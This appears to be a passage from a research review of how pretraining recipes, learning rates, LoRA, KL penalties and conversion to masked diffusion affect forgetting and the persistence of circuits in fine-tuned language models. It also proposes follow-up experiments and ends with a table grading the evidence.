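Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the pretraining recipe directly. They start from an approximation for small changes to the weights:

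```
forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature
```

Curvature here means how sharply the loss curves in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. Forgetting is proportional to this curvature and to the square of the distance the weights move.

Researchers pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on natural web text, some with the standard optimizer and some with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. When 60-million-parameter models were tuned on computer code to the same loss, their loss on pretraining text rose by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 without it. SAM also helped when the base models had equal pretraining loss, so the benefit did not come only from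 slower pretraining.

Changing only the learning-rate schedule helped too. Higher peak rates and shorter decay periods both reduced forgetting. Decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest period Watts and colleagues tried, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends no decay at all.

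The result also holds in a larger model with long pretraining. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with or without SAM. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version had forgotten 31% less. So a model can become less fragile even after very long pretraining, which would be surprising if token count alone determined fragility.

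These studies measure forgetting through loss and benchmark scores, so they don't show that the old mechanisms are gone. A sharp model could regain its old behaviour as easily as it lost it. Reverse fine-tuning the models with long and short pretraining would test this.

### Circuits during pretraining

Li and Subramani did look at components, in ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from a pretraining run of about 4 trillion tokens. For each prompt's circuit (again the top 10% of components), they calculated the share of components that appeared in at least 95% of the circuits for the same task.

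That share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, the share was 19% to 26% for completing a sentence with the right name, 7% to 19% for addition, and 15% or less for the other tasks.

If this pattern is general, a testbed with short pretraining may have unusually uniform circuits. A change to a few shared components would then affect every prompt, as claim 2 predicts. After long pretraining, different prompts depend on more varied components, so the same change in behaviour may require changing more of them.

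However, accuracy on most of the tasks was close to chance during the main stage. Early circuits could be uniform because the model processes every prompt in the same general way before it has a mechanism for the task. Name completion is a better case, because disabling a larger circuit (30% of components) clearly reduced accuracy from 9 billion tokens onwards. But the extra accuracy lost by disabling the circuit rather than a random set of components fell from 50–70% of normal accuracy to 9–13% after the final stage of pretraining. That stage combined a falling learning rate with 51 billion tokens of selected data, so either could be responsible. Li and Subramani did not fine-tune the checkpoints.

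To separate the effect of training length from that of learning rate decay, we could pretrain one model at a constant learning rate and save it after 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens. From each checkpoint, we would train two copies on the same additional text, one at a constant rate and one with the rate decaying to zero. We would then fine-tune all eight copies on the same task and compare how many components carry the change. If the number rises with pretraining tokens even in the copies without decay, training length matters independently of decay.

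### Learning rate and length of fine-tuning

Claim 5 predicts that old mechanisms survive less well at a high learning rate. Rofin and colleagues tested a related prediction in four real language models with about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3). They fine-tuned each at several learning rates on conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Among models that had reached the same training loss, those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability.

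Their internal representations had also moved further. Rofin and colleagues measured this as the average angle between the main directions of variation in the residual stream before and after fine-tuning. At any given training loss, a higher rate meant a larger angle.

The reason seems to be that large steps are less efficient. When Rofin and colleagues varied the length of a single step, the representations moved roughly in proportion, but the loss fell by less and less for each extra bit of length. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the large step is three times as long:

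| | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss per step | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Movement per step | 1 | 3 |
| Steps needed to lower the loss by 2.4 | 24 | 10 |
| Total movement | 24 | 30 |

A sharper base model had the same effect as a higher learning rate, which connects this result to pretraining. The effect also appeared in a synthetic test on a small network with 100 adjustable features. Large steps removed old features that the new task did not need, while small steps mostly kept them. Results from the testbed, the toy network and the real models agree on this point.

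The result supports claim 5 for representations, but it doesn't show what happened to any particular mechanism, because directions can rotate while the model still does the same computation in a new encoding. To find out, we would need to run the base model's circuit in models tuned at different rates and train new probes on those models.

Springer and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but could leave the model worse at the new task. When they chose the best rate for each new task, longer pretraining still led to more forgetting on four of the six tasks, including mathematics and code.

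There is less evidence about the number of steps. Rofin and colleagues found that their models' representations changed fastest at the start of fine-tuning, which fits the sudden early collapse in recall of old facts that Zheng and colleagues observed. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger tuning sets mainly refine and stabilize a circuit. Long fine-tuning can still make a model gradually lose individual facts, as OLMo 2 showed, so the number of steps may matter more for stored facts than for a circuit's structure.

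### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA trains few numbers, but that alone doesn't make it likely to produce a wrapper, because its update can change every weight in a matrix. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA update of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million weights. The update is the product of two thin matrices, and that product can change all the weights, though in at most 8 independent directions.

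The box-tracking models give the clearest comparison of mechanisms. Llama's original circuit was about equally faithful in Goat, which was tuned with LoRA, and in FLoat, which was tuned without it. LoRA therefore made almost no difference to how well the old circuit worked, at least for this pair of models and a task that neither was trained on.

LoRA may still reduce forgetting. Rofin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. LoRA may forget less because it learns less, so a fair comparison has to match its performance on the new task with that of full fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues theoretically that LoRA with a KL penalty encourages a model to ignore irrelevant details of a prompt. This could discourage some shortcuts, but the argument doesn't show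 what LoRA or the penalty does alone.

To isolate the effect of LoRA, we would fine-tune some copies of one model with full updates and others with LoRA at several ranks, using several learning rates for each method. Among copies that learned the new task equally well, we would compare how much of the old behaviour returns when we reset the same share of components.

### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

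Lee and colleagues conjectured that the KL penalty spread DPO's changes across GPT-2. If so, fine-tuning should produce distributed changes when it is constrained to keep a model's outputs close to the base model's, and localized changes otherwise.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning (GRPO) had no KL penalty and rewarded only correct answers. At similar performance on the new task, it preserved general abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

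The reason they give is that reinforcement learning works with the model's own answers. Suppose a model sees a picture of a 4 and only has to name some even digit. It starts with these probabilities:

| Answer | Base model | Own correct answers made more likely | Trained on the label "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from the base model | 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

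Both trained models always answer correctly, but the one trained on its own answers stayed much closer to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of training finds the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

In a synthetic task like this one, with a small image classifier, KL divergence on the new task (here with the roles of the two models reversed) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised tuning on the correct labels with the smallest possible divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

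*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. It estimated KL from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation. Still, KL probably influences forgetting without fully determining it.

This makes it hard to test the conjecture by removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. The model may stay close to its starting point anyway, so the versions with and without the penalty would hardly differ. The image-classifier experiment also distinguishes closeness in outputs from closeness in weights. Different measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, so a small KL does not guarantee a small change in the weights.

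### Does a KL penalty spread the change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the conjecture in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, once with a KL penalty and once without. The penalty made almost no difference to the share of weights that stayed the same, which was 69.8% with it and 68.8% without it. They also discuss gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, in this experiment, but it is unclear whether they removed it too.

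Their comparison of public models also counts against the conjecture. Supervised tuning usually has no KL penalty, yet it left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, compared with 68.5% to 96% for reinforcement learning and preference tuning. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that they list as having no KL penalty, spread its changes about evenly over the layers, so a distributed change evidently doesn't require the penalty.

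The similarity of the training data to the model's own output mattered more. Supervised tuning on the model's own correct answers left about 90% of weights unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged, despite its implicit KL constraint.

However, the number of changed weights is a poor measure of localization, because these sparse changes still occurred in nearly every matrix. Fine-tuning could also change almost all weights slightly and a few in late layers much more, and those few could cause the new behaviour.

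Rounding may also explain many of the "unchanged" weights. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a format with few digits of precision. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight has no effect. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with a more precise format, performance was the same and the apparent sparsity disappeared.

None of these studies varies only the KL penalty and measures which components carry the new behaviour, so the conjecture remains open. Changing β in DPO would not be enough, because β also affects how strongly the loss responds to each pair of answers. A better experiment would fine-tune GPT-2 on non-toxic continuations with an ordinary supervised loss and add a separate penalty:

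```
loss = supervised loss + λ × KL on ordinary text
```

We would train several copies with different values of λ, including zero, and compare the copies whose toxicity fell by the same amount. We would then copy activations from each tuned model into the base model, starting with a few components and adding more until the base model showed most of the fall in toxicity. If the conjecture is right, the number of components needed should rise with λ. We would keep the weights in a high-precision format so that rounding doesn't hide small changes.

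### From next-token prediction to masked diffusion

A larger change to the training objective has clearer effects. An ordinary language model predicts text from left to right, while a masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens over several rounds and can use the text on both sides of them. Developers can convert one into the other through further training instead of starting from random weights.

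*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two real autoregressive models with the masked diffusion models made from them. Qwen2.5-7B became Dream, and Llama-2-7B became DiffuLLaMA. Two of the tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and giving a later year, depend mainly on earlier text. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing phrase.

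For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the highest EAP-IG scores, using only questions that both versions answered correctly. They measured the overlap of these sets and the average layer in which the important components lay:

```
average layer = sum of (layer number × importance in that layer)
                / total importance
```

| Task | Overlap, Qwen pair | Overlap, Llama pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
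|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.19 | 0.09 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.29 | 0.05 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.01 | 0.03 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.23 | 0.02 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves old computation where it still suits the task and reorganizes it elsewhere. The average layers of the important components support this better than the overlaps do. On both tasks that need the whole sequence, the important components moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier. Overlap doesn't separate the tasks in the same way, since it was higher for infilling than for names in the Qwen pair and low for every task in the Llama pair.

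Even a low overlap can include important connections. Disabling the shared connections for names in the Qwen pair lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling an equal number of other connections left accuracy at 92.4%. Claim 1 may therefore hold for part of the name-completion mechanism. The large shift towards early layers on Countdown and infilling contradicts claim 3. Disabling the early components that Countdown relied on also did more damage than disabling late or random ones.

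But the objective may not be the cause, because conversion also brought new training data and a new way of reading the prompt. A model that can attend to later tokens from the first layer onwards could do more of its computation in its early layers. Kong and colleagues therefore attribute the change to the conversion as a whole. A useful control would be to train another copy of Qwen on the same data for the same number of steps, but still from left to right. A further copy could be trained to fill a gap in a single round using the text on both sides, which would help to separate the effect of access to later text from that of the diffusion process.

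### Which claims each cause threatens

| Cause | Claim it threatens | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broad pretraining data | 2, because the conditions for a small wrapper become rare | Weak and indirect |
| Long pretraining | 1 and 2 | Moderate for more forgetting in small models; weak for changes in mechanisms |
| Learning-rate decay in pretraining | 1 | Moderate for more forgetting; untested for mechanisms |
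| High learning rate in fine-tuning | 1, as claim 5 predicts | Fairly strong for forgetting and altered representations at about 1 billion parameters |
| Long fine-tuning | 1, especially for individual facts | Weak |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 1 and 2 | Weak; one direct comparison found almost no difference in the old circuit |
| KL penalty | 2 | Weak; the closest test found almost no effect on the number of changed weights |
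| Training on outside answers instead of the model's own | 1 | Moderate for more forgetting; weak for mechanisms |
| Conversion to masked diffusion | 1 and 3 | Moderate for a shift to early layers on two tasks; the objective's own effect is unknown |
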